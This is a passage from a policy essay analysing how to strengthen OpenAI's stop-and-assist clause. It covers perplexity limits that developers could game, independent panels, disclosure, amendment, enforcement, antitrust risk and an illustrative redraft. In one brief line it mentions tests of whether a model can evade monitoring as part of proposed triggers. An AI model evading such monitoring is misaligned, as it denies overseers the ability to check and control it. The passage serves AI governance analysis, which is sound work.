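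Manipulating a limit on pre-training perplexity could be quite simple. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a powerful model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would appear very weak by that measure. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in how a company trains its models.

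They also worry about advances that developers discover but don't use while a limit is in force. A company that later broke the limit could use them to leap ahead, so the temptation to break it would grow over time. They still favour the proposal, because a delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the lost ground, and because developers could improve a crude standard once they had one.

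Companies' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to test a rival's model. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test would have to stay secret, or a developer could train on the answers.

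Kaplan's evidence rules out using loss as the only trigger, but Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses later training and had proposed combining it with other measurements. Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

None of these measures directly shows that a developer is close to AGI as the Charter defines it. Perplexity can be measured precisely but is weak evidence of whether a system can do most economically valuable work. A better-than-even chance of AGI within two years is much closer to what the clause is about, but someone has to forecast it.

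### Who decides, and what they can see

The company's directors know the most about its models, but they have the most to lose by stopping. Independent experts have less at stake, but they depend on the company for information and can become too friendly with it, especially if it chooses and pays them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows how hard it is to hold a company's overseers accountable. According to the company's lawyers, Anthropic itself and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders would presumably sue trustees who cost them money but not trustees who allowed a profitable, unsafe strategy. A panel with the power to stop a company should therefore answer to somebody who doesn't own shares in it.

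The panel would also need evidence from inside several companies, and publishing it could help competitors move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a workable compromise. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This told readers how much they were taking on trust, though they couldn't check the reasoning themselves.

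Without outside evaluators, even a real sacrifice is hard to verify. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had also mentioned it in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A developer could make other promises more believable by repeating them in such documents.

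According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit would report incidents and check figures such as how much of its AI research is done by AI. Disclosure by one company may also prompt others to disclose, since Anthropic published its loss figures within weeks of OpenAI doing so. But OpenAI says it still makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

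### Who can change the promise, and who can enforce it

A company that can rewrite its promise alone will be most tempted to do so when the promise is about to apply. But taking away that power can leave the company bound to a poor measure. If OpenAI had locked in a perplexity limit in 2023, the limit would have missed most of the progress that followed. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

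A sensible compromise is to allow changes to the promise only with an outsider's consent and long notice. The notice should be at least as long as the period the trigger covers. If the clause applies when AGI is likely within two years, a company that needed to give only six months' notice could give it as the trigger approached and be free of the promise well before AGI arrived.

The enforcer could be an attorney general, another company with a contract, or a court. An attorney general represents the public and can't be bought out by investors, but may lack technical expertise or have political reasons to act or not. A rival with a contract would have a strong incentive to enforce it, but could also use it to hold back a competitor. Courts are slow, though they could act more quickly if asked to order something definite, such as a halt to a particular training run, than if asked to enforce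 a general promise to assist.

### The problem with competition law

Competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, so keeping a promise that is good for safety may be illegal. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines the stop-and-assist clause under Article 101, the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. The ban can apply to American companies that do business in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the American counterpart.

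Hua and Belfield concluded that a truly unilateral promise falls outside Article 101, because the ban covers only agreements. But regulators interpret "agreement" broadly. If several developers published similar clauses in response to one another, regulators might see a common understanding, which could break the law even if the companies never acted on it. The European Commission took a similar preliminary view of shipping companies that publicly announced future price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade its rivals to adopt the clause.

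That advice is awkward because the promise does much less good if no other developer makes a similar one, as Brockman recognised in 2019. Pachocki's common limits and the marchers' demand for a joint pause could raise the same legal question. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones companies could adopt individually, which should reduce the legal risk but may not remove it.

Carrying out the promise could also breach EU competition law. If OpenAI slowed down or moved its staff to safety research, it would probably stay within Article 101, provided that it made the decision independently. Joint research with the leader is riskier. Under the rules in force in 2021, such research could qualify for an exemption. But for improvements to existing technology, the partners' combined market share could not exceed 25%, a limit that two leading AI developers could easily pass.

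The clause is also meant for roughly the situation in which Hua and Belfield expect the most trouble, when both partners could have built the technology alone, are already close to launching it, and have no strong competitors left. They recommend cooperating earlier, leaving enough competitors outside the arrangement, and redirecting the company's work towards safety instead of closing it down.

American law treats some joint research more leniently. The Mercatus Center cites a 1993 act on cooperative research and says the economic reason to encourage such work is that companies usually can't capture the full benefit of basic discoveries. Shared safety research fits that reasoning much better than an agreement to stop developing products. Developers still fear an investigation, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic has asked for clearer rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate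 AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same concern about regulators abroad.

In his September 2026 statement, reported by The Free Press Journal, Altman said that developers need not wait for an exemption. He is right about steps a company can take alone, such as bringing in independent auditors or writing safety cases. His argument does not cover merging with a rival or agreeing with one to pause, for which an exemption or advance approval would be very useful.

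### An illustrative redraft

The table below redrafts the stop-and-assist clause using these elements. It is only an illustration, and the figures are examples.

| Element | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | We will stop competing with another developer and start assisting it if the panel finds that it has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, that its chance is at least as high as ours, and that its safety practices are at least as strong as ours. |
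| Measures | The panel will consider pretraining loss on a secret shared test, finished models' performance on real work, and how much AI is speeding up each developer's research. No single measure will settle the question. |
| Decider | The attorneys general of California and Delaware will appoint five panel members who have no financial interest in any AI developer. The panel will review the question every six months. |
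| Disclosure | We will give the panel's evaluators the same access as our own safety staff. The panel will publish its findings and say whether redacted evidence affected them. |
| Stopping | Within 30 days of a finding, we will stop all training that makes our models more capable. We may keep selling the models we have. |
| Assisting | We will offer our safety research to every developer that qualifies, and divide 10% of our computing power among them for safety work. If competition law prevents this, we will still stop. |
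| Amendment | We may change this clause only with the panel's consent and two years' notice. |
| Enforcement | This clause is part of our certificate of incorporation. Either attorney general may ask a court to order us to comply. |

The redraft separates stopping from assisting because stopping is safer than assisting under competition law. The redraft also lets several rivals qualify at once, so OpenAI wouldn't have to choose among them.

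The panel's forecast would probably cause the most disputes. Experts with the same evidence can easily disagree about whether a developer's chance is 40% or 60%, and a single member's vote could decide whether OpenAI stopped. The panel would also need information from rivals, who would not be bound by OpenAI's clause and might refuse to provide it.

Comparing safety practices would also be hard, because a company can have strict rules and follow them badly. Even an accurate comparison would show only that the rival was as careful as OpenAI, and both might be too careless to build AGI safely. OpenAI could also argue that a training run fixed faults in an existing model without making it more capable.

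The hardest choice is whether to add an exception to the promise for when a reckless third developer is close behind. Without one, OpenAI might have to withdraw even though doing so would do little to slow the race, and a careless company could still overtake the rival OpenAI was helping. But an exception could let OpenAI keep competing in almost every case, because it could nearly always point to a reckless developer.
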